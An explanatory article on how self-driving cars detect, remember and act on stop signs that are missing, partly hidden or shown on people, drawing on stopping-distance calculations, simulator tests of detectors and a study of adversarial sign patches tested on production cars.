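# How self-driving cars handle signs that are missing, hidden or shown on people

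## How a self-driving car reads signs and what out of distribution means

A self-driving car uses sensors and software to do some or all of the driving, which includes obeying traffic signs and signals designed for human eyes. A stop sign usually stands in full view where a driver would expect it, but a storm may knock it down, or a hedge or parked truck may hide it. A stop sign can also appear on a billboard, a shirt, or a crossing guard's paddle.

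A self-driving car's perception system consists of the sensors and software that turn camera, lidar and radar data into a description of the road scene. The system can fail to report a sign that is present and applies to the car (a missed sign, or false negative), or it can report a sign that does not exist or does not apply to the car (a false sign, or false positive). A missed stop sign can send the car into crossing traffic, and a false one can make it brake when drivers behind don't expect it.

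### From pixels to braking

A car is approaching a stop sign at 30 miles per hour, about 13 metres per second. Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, who built a complete sign-reading system at the chipmaker Qualcomm, report in *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) that at 200 metres the sign may fill only 10 by 10 pixels of the camera image. The sign's width in the image is inversely proportional to its distance, so at 50 metres it is roughly 40 pixels across. Better cameras can identify signs from farther away. The driverless taxi company Waymo claims on its help page *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads* that its fifth-generation cameras identify stop signs more than 500 metres away.

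Waymo's cars also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, and radar, but they rely mainly on cameras to read signs because a sign's meaning lies in its colour, lettering and symbols. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe lidar and radar as auxiliary for this task in their survey, *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*. Lidar helps by measuring how far away a panel is, since a small near object and a large distant one can look the same in a single camera image. Road signs also have a reflective coating that returns laser pulses strongly from the front but not from the back. Lazar and colleagues use this difference to catch backs of signs that their classifier had labelled as fronts. In principle, the strength of the return would also distinguish a metal sign from one printed on cotton. Waymo (2021) describes using lidar to help establish that a stop sign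 in the camera image is a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on a bus.

The image goes to the detector, a neural network that marks objects and gives each one a class and a confidence score. Usually, the network computes a score $p_k$ for every class $k$ for each candidate box. The software takes the class with the highest score and keeps the box only if that score reaches a threshold $\theta$. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for stop signs at 0.20 and counted any lower score as zero. They chose that number for their own test, not as a general safety benchmark. Lowering the threshold detects some signs that would otherwise be missed but also produces more false detections, and no threshold eliminates both errors as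 long as some real signs score below some false ones.

A single frame is weak evidence, so a tracker links the boxes from successive frames into one object. On a set of deliberately difficult scenes, Lazar and colleagues' detector alone reached a recall of 0.73 (the share of real signs that it found) and a precision of 0.66 (the share of its reports that were real). Two standard trackers raised precision to 0.70 and 0.72 by discarding brief false detections, but recall fell to 0.68 and 0.69. Such trackers assume that an object crosses the image at constant speed, while a roadside sign speeds up and grows in the image as the car nears it. A tracker that modelled this motion reached a recall of 0.74 and a precision of 0.71. The same paper reports that the full pipeline missed only 0.49% of signs across 221,068 sequences of the company's private data. A recall of 0.74 means missing 26%, so the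 reported miss rate depends heavily on the choice of scenes and probably on the way of counting.

Tracking helps remove false detections that come and go, but it will not remove one caused by a sign pictured on a billboard, because the picture stays in view as steadily as a real sign.

Lazar and colleagues then estimate how much of the sign is hidden, whether its face is readable, and whether it applies to the car's path. At this stage they exclude signs far from the drivable area and, for the moment, signs more than 100 metres away. At 30 metres per second, a car has about 3.3 seconds to react to a sign 100 metres away. Zhao and colleagues list linking a sign to its lane and its rule among the field's unsolved problems.

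Some self-driving cars also use a stored map. Waymo maps every street in a new area in detail, including stop signs, before starting service there. The map prior is what the car expects at a place, based on this map, before its sensors detect anything there. Waymo (2020) compares the map to memory and describes software that checks it against live sensor data to find changes in the road. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) treats the map as one more input beside the sensors, which frees computing power for new things such as a temporary stop sign.

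A mismatch between the map and the camera is useful, but it can have several causes. Something may be hiding the sign, a crew may have removed it since the survey, or the car's estimate of its own position may have drifted. Vassilev and colleagues raise this last problem, along with late map updates.

A camera-based system with a less detailed map has less information to check against what its cameras see. Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page in the Model S manual, describes a feature that relies on forward-facing cameras and GPS data. An older Model Y edition of the same page warns that even the latest map data omits some stop signs, so the car may ignore an intersection when something blocks the camera's view of it.

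The last step belongs to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed. It has to begin braking early enough. Vassilev and colleagues compute the distance for a comfortable stop as

$$sd = \frac{s \times r}{3.6} + \frac{s^2}{250 \times f}$$

where $s$ is speed in kilometres per hour, $r$ is reaction time in seconds and $f$ is the friction of the road. At 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time, the result is 25.84 metres on dry asphalt ($f = 0.75$) and 50.72 metres on wet ($f = 0.25$). The confidence score has to clear the threshold before the car comes that close. A car that detects the sign at 200 metres has about eleven seconds in hand even on the wet road. If the sign first comes into view at 40 metres, the car can still stop comfortably in the dry and cannot in the wet.

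### End-to-end models, and who is responsible

Some companies train one network to go from camera images to driving decisions. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that Tesla's head of AI software contrasted this approach with rivals' separate perception, planning and control systems. Such a network doesn't have to produce a list of signs with scores or have a threshold that an engineer can adjust, so the only visible evidence of a missed stop sign may be that the car fails to brake.

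Waymo's and Tesla's systems differ less than the marketing suggests. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, a Waymo researcher says that "end-to-end" refers to a way of training in which error signals flow back through the whole network, and that a network with separate parts can also be trained this way. Waymo trains its own network this way. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast encoder that fuses the sensor data and outputs objects, a slower vision-language model (a network that handles images and text together) for rare scenes, and a decoder that turns both into possible trajectories. Because the encoder outputs objects, engineers can check whether it found the sign.

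A separate layer checks each trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo does not say whether that layer has its own information about signs. If it has none, it cannot enforce a stop sign that the rest of the system missed.

In driver assistance, which the industry calls Level 2, the person at the wheel is responsible for the driving and must be ready to act at any moment. Tesla's *About Self-Driving* assigns that duty to the driver for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), so a missed sign leads to a crash only if the driver misses it too.

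Driverless operation (Level 4) has no such person. The software works within an operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions for which its developer designed it. Within that domain, it has to cope alone or call on remote assistance, human staff who answer the car's questions from a distance without steering it. The engineer Phil Koopman points out in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the car has to recognise that it needs help, but machine learning tends to be over-confident in the very situations its training didn't cover well enough.

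### A fixed list of answers

Zhao and colleagues describe most sign recognition as assigning labels from a closed set, or fixed list. If the list has forty kinds of sign, the detector can label any patch of the image as one of those forty or report nothing. When it encounters a kind of sign that isn't on the list, it either picks the nearest match or reports nothing. It has no class for "picture of a stop sign" unless someone has added that class and labelled examples of it.

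The detector also has no output for "a sign should be here". Two junctions could look identical even though a truck flattened the stop sign at one last night and the other never had a sign. The detector computes its output from the pixels alone, so it gives the same output for both. The car can tell the junctions apart only from other information, such as the map prior, or if the images differ after all, for example because one shows a stop line painted on the road. The detector's output at the first junction is correct because there is no sign to detect, but the car may still break the law.

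The detector therefore fails differently in each of the three cases. When a sign is missing, there is nothing to detect, so no threshold helps. When a sign is partly hidden, the evidence is weak. To use made-up numbers, the visible part of a stop sign might score 0.15 and be rejected under a threshold of 0.20. A lower threshold, a few more frames or a better viewpoint can allow the car to detect it. A printed sign, such as one on a shirt, might score 0.95, and a threshold high enough to reject it would also reject most real signs.

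### What out of distribution means

An input is out of distribution when it is unlike a model's training data, so the model's measured accuracy no longer applies. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection*, Ronecker, Foutter and colleagues (2025) stress that the term is relative to a given model, so an input that is unusual for one model may be ordinary for another. Koopman pictures the training data as clusters of points, one for dry days and one for wet days. A frozen road lies far outside both clusters. A road still damp after rain lies between them, and the model may arbitrarily treat it as fully dry or fully wet.

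Lazar and colleagues measured how much such a shift can reduce a detector's performance. They trained their detector on driving data from 14 European countries, where its average precision was 0.55. This score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the detector finds more signs, places the boxes more accurately and makes fewer false reports. On Qualcomm's data from more than 60 countries, recorded with an identical sensor configuration, it scored 0.38. Further training on Qualcomm's data raised the score there to 0.65, so the drop came from signs and scenes that the first training set had not covered, rather than simply from a harder test.

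More data of the right kind fixed that failure. Errors caused by a stop sign on a billboard are harder to fix this way, because a detector's training data may already include plenty of stop signs and billboards. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, call such a case a semantic anomaly, meaning familiar objects in a combination that changes their meaning. Tesla cars have braked for stop signs on billboards, and Elhafsi and colleagues argue that no single component is clearly to blame, because the image does contain a stop sign. Even a detector that measured its own uncertainty perfectly could detect the sign with high confidence. The anomaly is in the relation between the sign and what it appears on, and a detector that scores each box separately does not represent that relation.

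How the car responds to a detected sign depends on its planner. Elhafsi and colleagues used a simulation to test a simple planner that stopped the car at the point on its route nearest to any detected stop sign. All of their staged anomalies made the car stop somewhere unsafe, such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. A commercial planner with a map has more information, so the result shows that a detection alone can cause an unsafe stop, but not how often this would happen in real traffic.

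Being out of distribution is also different from being outside the operational design domain, which the developer defines in advance by conditions such as city streets, daylight and dry weather. A man in a stop-sign shirt can walk along a dry city street at noon, within the domain, even if the car's training data contained nothing like him.

### A picture and an order

A stop sign shown on a person is not always an order to stop. On a T-shirt or a backpack, two of Koopman's examples, it has no authority. The paddle that a crossing guard holds out is a real order, but a car that stops for it should stay stopped, rather than give way and drive on as it would at a sign on a post. If the guard lets the paddle hang at her side, the car should disregard it, even though the octagon may be just as visible. A fixed sign still means the same thing when someone rests a hand on its pole.

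Simple fixes therefore tend to replace one error with another. A car that ignores every stop sign attached to a person will correctly ignore the one on a shirt, but it will also ignore a crossing guard's paddle. A car that obeys only mapped signs has the same problem, since neither the shirt nor the paddle is on any map. The software has to work out who has the sign, how they are holding or wearing it, and whether they have the authority to stop traffic, and the class label "stop sign" contains none of that information.

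A driverless car has no one inside to catch these errors, so the developer needs good reason to be confident in the car before it drives. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. For a driverless car, the safety case must cover the rare sign situations that can occur within its operational design domain, including the four below.

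| Case | What the detector receives | Typical error | Danger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missing sign | Nothing to react to | The car applies no stop rule | It enters the junction without stopping |
| Hidden sign | Weak or late evidence | Missed sign, or detection too close to the junction | It runs the sign or brakes too late |
| Picture of a sign on a shirt or billboard | Strong evidence of the wrong thing | False sign | It stops in moving traffic and another vehicle hits it from behind |
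| Stop paddle held out by a crossing guard | Strong evidence of a real order | The software dismisses the paddle as a picture, or stops and then drives on | It drives at people in the crossing |

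## Signs that are partly hidden

A sign is occluded when something blocks all or part of it from the sensor's view. Hedges, parked vans, lamp posts and pedestrians all block stop signs, and Zhao and colleagues (2026) still list occlusion among the conditions that limit sign recognition. A partly hidden stop sign may still be recognisable, because its outline, colour and lettering each help to identify it. US rules require these signs to be reflective or lit so that drivers see the same shape and a similar colour by day and night, according to *Regulatory Signs, Barricades, and Gates* (2009), a chapter from a superseded edition of the federal sign manual. Software relies on much the same features. NIST's *Traffic Sign Recognition Use Case Profile* describes separating the image by colour as one step in recognising signs.

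Leaves across one corner of a stop sign break its outline but leave most of the red and the word visible. A pole in front of the middle splits the lettering. Snow or a sticker covers the colour and letters but leaves the eight-sided outline intact, and a parked truck can hide the whole sign. The effect of each loss depends on what the network learned from its training images, so engineers have to measure it.

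A hedge that covers half of a sign causes more trouble from far away. At 200 metres, the whole sign may fill only 100 pixels, so the hedge leaves 50 visible. At 50 metres, it leaves about 800. Occlusion therefore tends to delay recognition rather than prevent it, which can be just as dangerous.

### Recognising a sign in time

A detector that first recognises a half-hidden stop sign from five metres away is counted as successful in an accuracy table, but a car doing 30 miles per hour can't stop in that distance. Highway engineers have long had to deal with this problem for human drivers. The US sign manual requires a "Stop Ahead" sign wherever drivers can't see the stop sign in time to respond, a rule that the University of South Florida's *Stop Ahead, Outline* reproduces from the 2003 edition. The current manual, the Federal Highway Administration's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023), still has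 a section on these advance signs. *Traffic Sign Timely Visual Recognizability Evaluation Based on 3D Measurable Point Clouds* (2017) treats a sign as unrecognisable if drivers can't make it out until they are too close to react, and lists occlusion, road curvature and mounting height among the causes.

To stop at a partly hidden sign, a self-driving car must recognise it from at least the stopping distance away. Vassilev and colleagues put that distance at 25.84 metres on dry asphalt and 50.72 metres on wet for a car travelling at 30 miles per hour with a one-second reaction time. The car travels 13.41 metres before the brakes act, then another 12.43 metres while braking on dry asphalt (with a friction coefficient of 0.75) or 37.31 metres on wet (with a coefficient of 0.25).

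Rain triples the braking distance but does not change the reaction distance. The researchers cite average reaction times of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated cars in California, and up to 8 seconds when the system disengages. Each extra second adds 13.4 metres to the stopping distance at this speed.

The stop is a hard one, although they call it comfortable. Braking from 30 miles per hour within 12.4 metres requires a deceleration of about 7.2 metres per second squared, which uses nearly all the grip available on dry asphalt at that friction. At a gentler 3 metres per second squared, the whole stop would take about 43 metres. A car that recognises the sign at 26 metres on a dry road has just enough room to stop.

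The stopping-distance formula also works backwards. If a car with reaction time $r$ recognises the sign at a distance of $d$ metres on a road with friction $f$, the highest speed, in kilometres per hour, from which it can still stop is

$$s_{max} = 125f\left(\sqrt{\left(\frac{r}{3.6}\right)^2 + \frac{4d}{250f}} - \frac{r}{3.6}\right)$$

*Autonomous Shuttles for Last-Mile Connectivity* (2019) describes a university shuttle whose lidar could detect a stop sign from as far as 20 metres away, but did so reliably only from 10. That was enough because the shuttle travelled at about 3 metres per second. By the paper's formula, stopping from that speed over 10 metres takes a deceleration of only 0.45 metres per second squared (the paper prints 0.15). Few passengers would accept a city taxi that always drove this slowly, so a faster car has to recognise signs from farther away or have advance information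 about where to slow down.

### Five detectors on 2,028 approaches

Vassilev and colleagues used this deadline to test five off-the-shelf detectors: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, DETR50, DETR101 and RT-DETR. All five were trained on COCO, a large public collection of labelled everyday photographs, rather than on driving data. The researchers compare this training to the general knowledge people have before they go to driving school.

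In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, a car drove straight towards a stop sign at a constant 30 miles per hour while the detectors processed its camera images. The first set of tests used three levels each of cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, giving $3^5 = 243$ combinations of weather and light. The researchers tested each combination with the sign in four states, for a total of 972 scenarios. The sign was in full view, slightly hidden by an ambulance, hidden further by the same ambulance, or, at the highest level of difficulty, under "perceptual camouflage". This term apparently means that a fire truck was parked behind the sign, which covered none of it but made it hard to tell from its background.

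A second set of 1,056 scenarios used the most extreme weather the simulator allowed. It also added a tree, two kinds of bush, a pole, a pedestrian, graffiti, a low-resolution sign and adversarial patches, printed patterns designed to mislead a neural network.

At each distance, the researchers averaged the five detectors' confidence scores for the stop sign, after setting any score below 0.20 to zero. To pass, this mean had to reach 0.75 before the car came within 25.55 metres of the sign and stay at or above 0.75 for the rest of the approach. The second condition matters because a planner that loses the sign halfway through braking might release the brakes. (The distance is slightly shorter than the 25.84 metres of the worked example, probably because the simulated measurements were 3 metres apart and 25.55 was one of them.)

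A mean score of 0.75 across five detectors is a strict requirement. The scores must total at least 3.75 and none can exceed 1, so at least four detectors must report the sign. If one reports nothing, the other four must average 0.94. The test therefore measures broad agreement among detectors, and an approach can fail it even if the best detector found the sign in good time.

With the sign in full view and the weather clear, mean confidence rose steadily and passed 0.75 well before the deadline. Many other scenarios had similar results. The researchers highlight eight approaches that failed, all involving the ambulance, the tree or a sign with altered contrast, texture and colour. They do not publish a pass rate for each obstruction, and they give no separate figures for the bushes, the pole or the simulated pedestrian.

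| Obstruction or change | Conditions | Mean confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it passed 0.75 for good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ambulance | Clear day | About 0 | Under 13.55 m |
| Ambulance | Rainy night | Negligible | About 12.5 m |
| Ambulance | Rainy day | 0.05 | 11 to 12 m |
| Ambulance | Night with cloud, rain and fog | Negligible | 11 to 12 m |
| Tree | Dusk with heavy rain and fog | 0.70 | About 8 m |
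| Altered sign | Clear, high sun | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign | Clear, sun ahead | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Altered sign | Thick fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11 to 12 m |

The ambulance on a clear day gives the plainest result. A car that starts reacting 13.55 metres from the sign, with a reaction time of one second, has 14 centimetres left to brake, so it passes the sign at almost 30 miles per hour. With a reaction time of 0.82 seconds, it passes at about 27. To stop in time on a dry road, the car would have needed to approach at 19 miles per hour or less. No plausible confidence threshold would have made it brake in time, because mean confidence at the deadline was effectively zero.

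In the other ambulance cases, darkness, rain and fog delayed recognition by only another metre or two. Vassilev and colleagues report that fog and low light affected the detectors most overall, but for a sign behind an ambulance, the ambulance mattered far more than the weather.

Geometry probably explains why these four distances are so close together. Suppose that a sign stands $a$ metres to the right of the camera's path, that the road side of a parked vehicle is $b$ metres to the right of the same path, and that the vehicle's front end is $g$ metres short of the sign. The camera has a clear line to the sign only when its distance $d$ from the sign satisfies

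$$d \leq \frac{g \times a}{a - b}$$

With made-up values of 4 metres for $a$, 2 for $b$ and 6 for $g$, the view clears at 12 metres. If the driver had parked 6 metres further back, it would clear at 24. Better training might have helped here, because the ambulance hid only part of the sign, but it can't help when a sign is completely out of view.

The approach past the tree failed in a different way. The mean confidence at the deadline was 0.70, so the five detectors' scores added up to 3.5 and at least four of them had already reported the sign. This moment would have counted as a success with a slightly lower threshold. Confidence then rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres, but fell well below it again and fluctuated until the car was about 8 metres away.

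The researchers used the dry-road deadline in every scenario, including this one, which had the heaviest rain the simulator could produce. On wet asphalt, with their example friction of 0.25, the car would have needed to recognise the sign from 50.72 metres away. Across the friction range they quote for wet or icy asphalt, 0.6 down to 0.1, that distance runs from 29 to 107 metres. Their test is therefore too lenient in the wet, even though the 0.75 threshold is strict.

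Nothing blocked the altered sign, so this case shows what happens when colour and texture change but the outline stays the same. In clear weather under a high sun, mean confidence was about 0.65 from 43.55 to 34.55 metres, then fell to 0.15 at 31.55 metres. It had recovered to 0.40 by the deadline and to 0.70 three metres later, but was down to 0.42 at 16.55 metres. When confidence was lowest, the spread between the detectors narrowed, so an alarm that relies on disagreement between models might have missed the problem. The case with the sun ahead is harder to interpret because the researchers describe it as severe glare but place the sun ten degrees below the horizon, the same setting that represents night in two of the ambulance cases.

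### Two drives with a real car

The researchers also drove a real car towards a real stop sign partly hidden by a person standing in front of it. A human driver kept control on both runs. The car carried lidar and radar, but the detectors received only the camera images.

In the run at 10 miles per hour, the car needed only 5.84 metres to stop, according to the formula. Mean confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres and generally stayed high until 12 metres. It fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres, then passed 0.75 again at about 7 metres. The researchers classify the run as unsafe because a planner could have stopped braking during the drop. That verdict is harsh for a car with software that retains signs it has detected, which would have had 16 metres of good detections to use. Confidence had also recovered while the car still had room to stop.

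The run at 25 miles per hour was worse. Mean confidence stayed at or near zero from 39 metres until after the car had passed the 19.8-metre deadline, and none of the five detectors found a stop sign in that stretch. Confidence passed 0.75 just before 13 metres. At that speed, a car with a one-second reaction time travels 11.2 metres before it brakes, so it would cross the line at about 22 miles per hour.

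The researchers made only one run at each speed, so speed may not explain the difference between the runs. Motion blur increases with speed, but the person may also have stood or moved differently. The runs do confirm that both late recognition and sudden drops in confidence occur with real images.

### What the choice of detectors limits

A commercial car would probably have done better on several of these approaches. Its developer trains the detector on road scenes, including distant signs and signs behind branches, and a tracker carries detections from one frame to the next. The car may also have a map that contains the stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues tested none of this, so their distances are for five general-purpose detectors that processed each image separately.

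The researchers acknowledge that the CARLA simulator's images are not photorealistic, its weather effects are simplified and its camera produces sharp pictures even at high speed. But the detectors found the fully visible sign in good time, so unfamiliar graphics alone can't explain why they failed when the ambulance was in the way. The comparison between approaches with and without an obstruction is more reliable than any single measured distance.

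They propose using such results to define a car's operational design domain. This could work for fog, because a car can measure visibility and its operator can keep it off the road. But a delivery van can block a sign on any street, even in clear weather, so a developer would have to exclude most of the city to avoid that situation.

Testing every combination of weather and obstruction also becomes unmanageable as the number of combinations grows, which kept the researchers from adding more factors or finer steps. They suggest random sampling, or a search that concentrates on scenarios similar to those that have already caused problems. NCCoE's *Autonomous Vehicle Vision* describes a related NIST project that is building a public dataset and a testbed of difficult road conditions. The project's white papers are still in preparation.

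### Training on hidden signs

If detectors fail because their training images show mostly whole signs, adding partly hidden ones should help. Gimaletdinova, Akpaeva and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training a Neural Network for Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification*, starting with 5,746 photographs that volunteers had taken of 26 kinds of sign in real streets. Some kinds had as few as one photograph of a fully visible sign, so the researchers used only the 12 best-represented kinds and added images from another public dataset. The 12 included the give-way sign but not the stop sign.

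A network called YOLO11x, trained on 11,000 images of fully visible signs, identified 95% of visible signs and 64% of partly hidden ones. It did worst when more than 50 to 60% of the sign was covered. Two other networks with the same kind of training, EfficientNetB0 and ResNet, identified 56% and 52% of the partly hidden signs.

The researchers trained four networks on data that included hidden signs. A small network they designed reached 96% accuracy. VGG16, an older general-purpose network, reached 99%, but only after they retrained all its layers. They retrained just the output layer of EfficientNetB0 and ResNet, which reached about 51% and 52%.

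The researchers don't report a pair of scores for one network trained the same way on both sets of images, so some of the gap between 64% and 99% may come from the choice of network or the amount of retraining. They also don't break down the 96% and 99% scores by visible and hidden signs. The fall from 95% to 64% is firmer evidence, because it comes from testing a single trained network on both kinds of sign.

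Artificial obstructions were a poor substitute for real ones in training. The researchers pasted squares, stripes and other shapes over pictures of visible signs and trained YOLO11x and their own network on the edited pictures. Accuracy on real hidden signs ranged from 55% to 82%. A black square has a sharp edge and a uniform colour, unlike a branch, so the networks may have learned to handle squares rather than real obstructions. The researchers suggest that more realistic textures, mixed with real photographs, might work better.

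Other methods try to make better use of the parts of a sign that remain visible. Among the earlier work that Gimaletdinova and colleagues review, Mannan and colleagues (2022) gave priority to these parts and reached a precision of 0.81 and recall of 0.79 on a mixture of visible and hidden signs. Luo, Wu and Li (2023) merged several frames from a moving car to reconstruct the whole sign. Merging suits an obstruction such as a pole, which covers a different strip of the sign as the car moves, but it needs several usable frames before the car has to respond.

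None of these accuracy figures includes a distance, so a network can score 99% on volunteers' photographs, some of them 3,472 by 4,640 pixels, and still recognise a sign too late from a moving car. Published scores can also leave out the hardest signs. Lazar and colleagues estimate how much of each sign is hidden, and they describe using these estimates to remove badly obscured signs from detector benchmarks, so that poor visibility doesn't count against the detector. In their results section, however, they say that they evaluated all objects up to 200 metres without filtering, so it is unclear which of their scores this affects. Removing obscured signs makes sense for comparing two detectors, but a car still has to obey those signs.

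### From detection to driving

Late recognition matters because it affects what the car does next, and *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) measures the driving itself. The benchmark runs in the CARLA simulator as a closed loop, which means that the system's own steering and braking determine what its sensors receive next. It has 200 short routes in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one presents a kind of situation familiar from the simulator, and the other changes one thing about it. Any difference in score should therefore come from that change.

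The researchers ran seven learned driving models three times each. They combined the driving score and the success rate (the percentage of successful routes) into a harmonic mean, which is low if either part is low. Across all 17 types of changed scenario, the harmonic mean was on average 16.3% lower on the changed routes than on the familiar ones, and the success rate was 22.8% lower. Three of the models drove poorly even on familiar routes, so the detailed analysis covers the other four: HiP-AD, which uses six cameras; SimLingo, a vision-language model with one front camera; TransFuser++, which combines cameras and lidar; and PlanT 2.0, which receives the true positions of objects from the simulator.

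In the ObscuredStop scenario, the researchers put one of five textures, including snow and stickers, on the face of a stop sign. The matched route has the same sign without the texture. This is a narrower test than blocking the sign with a hedge or an ambulance, because the sign's outline stays visible and nothing blocks the approaching car's view of it.

Three of the four models, HiP-AD, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0, drove as well with the texture as without it. PlanT 2.0 takes object positions from the simulator instead of a camera, so only the other two results are evidence of visual robustness.

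SimLingo committed stop-sign infractions in 6% of runs with clean signs and 33% of runs with textured ones. The failures came with the snow and sticker textures, which cover more of the sign than the others. SimLingo still identified the signs but stopped too far from the line, which the simulator penalises as an infraction. Stopping early is much safer than driving through, although a car that waits too far back may not see cross traffic. The sample is also small. A hundred pairs over 17 types of scenario is about six pairs per type, or 18 runs for each model, so 6% and 33% would be one run and six runs.

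Gerstenecker and colleagues give no separate overall score for ObscuredStop, but group it with other scenarios where the car must slow or stop for something that looks unfamiliar, such as a deer in the road or a car that brakes with its brake lights off. In this group, the harmonic mean fell by 5.6% for HiP-AD, 6.2% for PlanT 2.0, 7.8% for TransFuser++ and 9.0% for SimLingo. The four models' average fall was 33.6% when they had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles and 53.6% when they needed behaviour they had rarely or never seen in training.

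The models may have coped with obscured signs by recognising them, or they may have relied on something else at the junction, such as the word STOP painted on the road. Other results make the second explanation a serious possibility. When the researchers removed the main warning sign from a roadworks scene, TransFuser++'s score fell from 33 points to zero, although the obstacle was still there. PlanT 2.0's score fell from 100 to zero when they removed the cones. The researchers deleted a STOP marking from one part of the simulated town so that others could test for reliance on painted markings, but they report no separate result for it. A third version of each route, with no stop sign at all, would help to settle the question, because a model that still stopped there would be responding to something else at the junction.

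A car that can see only part of a sign can slow down until the view improves. The four models rarely drove that cautiously in unfamiliar situations. When trucks, vans or hay bales blocked the whole road, the correct response was to stop and wait, but even TransFuser++, which did best, did not stop reliably. In one run, it correctly detected a vehicle across its path but planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle.

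## Signs and orders that pass out of view

A car may detect a stop sign in time and then lose sight of it when a van pulls in ahead. The car's next action depends on whether its software keeps the earlier detection, and for how long. In Vassilev and colleagues' two runs with a real car, keeping earlier detections would have made up for the sudden drop in confidence in the slower run, but not for the late recognition in the faster one.

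### Three kinds of memory

When a new frame contains no box that matches a tracked object, the tracker predicts where the object should be and keeps tracking it for a short time in case it reappears. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) puts the usual limit at about three seconds, after which the tracker deletes the object. A short limit makes sense for things that move. A pedestrian who steps behind a van could be in many places a few seconds later, and a tracker that never deleted anything would keep tracking people who had long since left.

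Because a stop sign on a post doesn't move, the software can work out its position on the road and store it until the car has driven past, however long that takes. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorization. At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 40 metres in three seconds, so a tracker alone will cover many of the periods when a sign is out of view. Spatial memorization matters more when the car is slow or stationary, such as when it waits for a minute behind a truck that hides the sign.

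An order from a person lasts until an event ends it, rather than ending at a place or after a set time. If a police officer holds up a hand, the driver has to wait until the officer waves the car on or stops directing traffic. The software needs to store the duty to wait and the events that end it.

| What the software keeps | When it lets go | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A tracked object | Within about three seconds of the last detection | It drops a sign that a stationary truck is hiding |
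| A sign at a place | When the car passes that place | It keeps a false sign as long as a real one |
| An order from a person | When the person releases the car or stops directing traffic | It misses the release, and the car goes on waiting |

### Four cars on a rooftop

While investigating attacks on sign detectors, Wang and colleagues discovered how long production cars keep a sign in memory. Other security researchers had designed printed patterns that make a detector miss a real sign, but had tested them mostly on academic networks. Wang and colleagues wanted to know whether the patterns work on production cars.

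The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, labelled C1 to C4. The four come from a list of five models (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but the paper doesn't identify which one was left out. Each car has a driver-assistance feature that shows the driver the signs it has recognised. C1 recognises stop signs, C3 and C4 recognise speed limits, and C2 recognises both.

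The researchers drove the cars at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a parking structure, on sunny afternoons, starting about 50 metres from the sign. They tried three published attack methods, each with patterns computed from two publicly available networks, on the five available pairings of car and sign. They ran each of the 30 combinations three times. All the cars displayed the unaltered signs every time.

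The attack had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations. In the other two, both against the stop sign in C2, it hid the sign in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% against networks other than the ones used to design the patterns.

Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts every car that five brands sold that year, but the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands. They also tested in good light at walking pace, so the results give little evidence about performance in rain or at traffic speeds.

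To find out why the attacks did so badly, the researchers tested how long the cars kept a sign in memory. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, took the sign away for 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and then drove past the empty spot. C1 lost the sign from memory within 20 seconds in every run, while C2, C3 and C4 still kept it after 60 seconds.

The speed-limit result is especially clear because these cars don't display a new limit until they are halfway past the sign, where the limit begins to apply. When the car displayed the number a minute later while beside an empty spot, the number could only have come from a stored detection.

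There is less evidence for stop signs, because only C1 and C2 recognise them. Of those two, only C2 kept the sign after it passed out of view. The tests also measured what the display showed, which may differ from what a car does when it controls its own brakes. None of the four cars was a driverless taxi.

The manufacturers' networks probably differ so much from the public ones that most of the attack patterns would have failed even without memory. Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason for the failures, because if one brief detection is enough to store the sign, a pattern has to defeat the detector at every moment of the approach. Their own results fit this explanation badly, since the only car that the attacks beat, C2, has memory, while C1 displayed its stop sign in all 18 attacked runs without it.

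A car's memory of signs changes what an attack's reported success rate means. Suppose an attack works in half the frames as the car approaches. The usual measure gives it a 50% success rate, whether it aims to hide a real sign or create a false one. But if the car stores every detection, the hiding attack fails completely, because the car detects the sign in the other half of the frames, while the attack that creates a false sign succeeds completely. When Wang and colleagues rescored earlier hiding attacks on this basis, some with published success rates of roughly 50 to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

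### One detection or none

The same reasoning applies when the cause is a branch or poor light instead of an attacker. Call each chance to detect the sign a look, and count only the looks that come early enough for the car to stop. If look $i$ detects a real sign with probability $p_i$, a car with lasting memory misses the sign only when every look fails. If the looks are independent, the probability of that is

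$$P(\text{miss}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - p_i)$$

Now take a stretch of road with no sign, where look $i$ produces a false detection with probability $q_i$. One is enough to put a false sign into memory, so

$$P(\text{false sign}) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - q_i)$$

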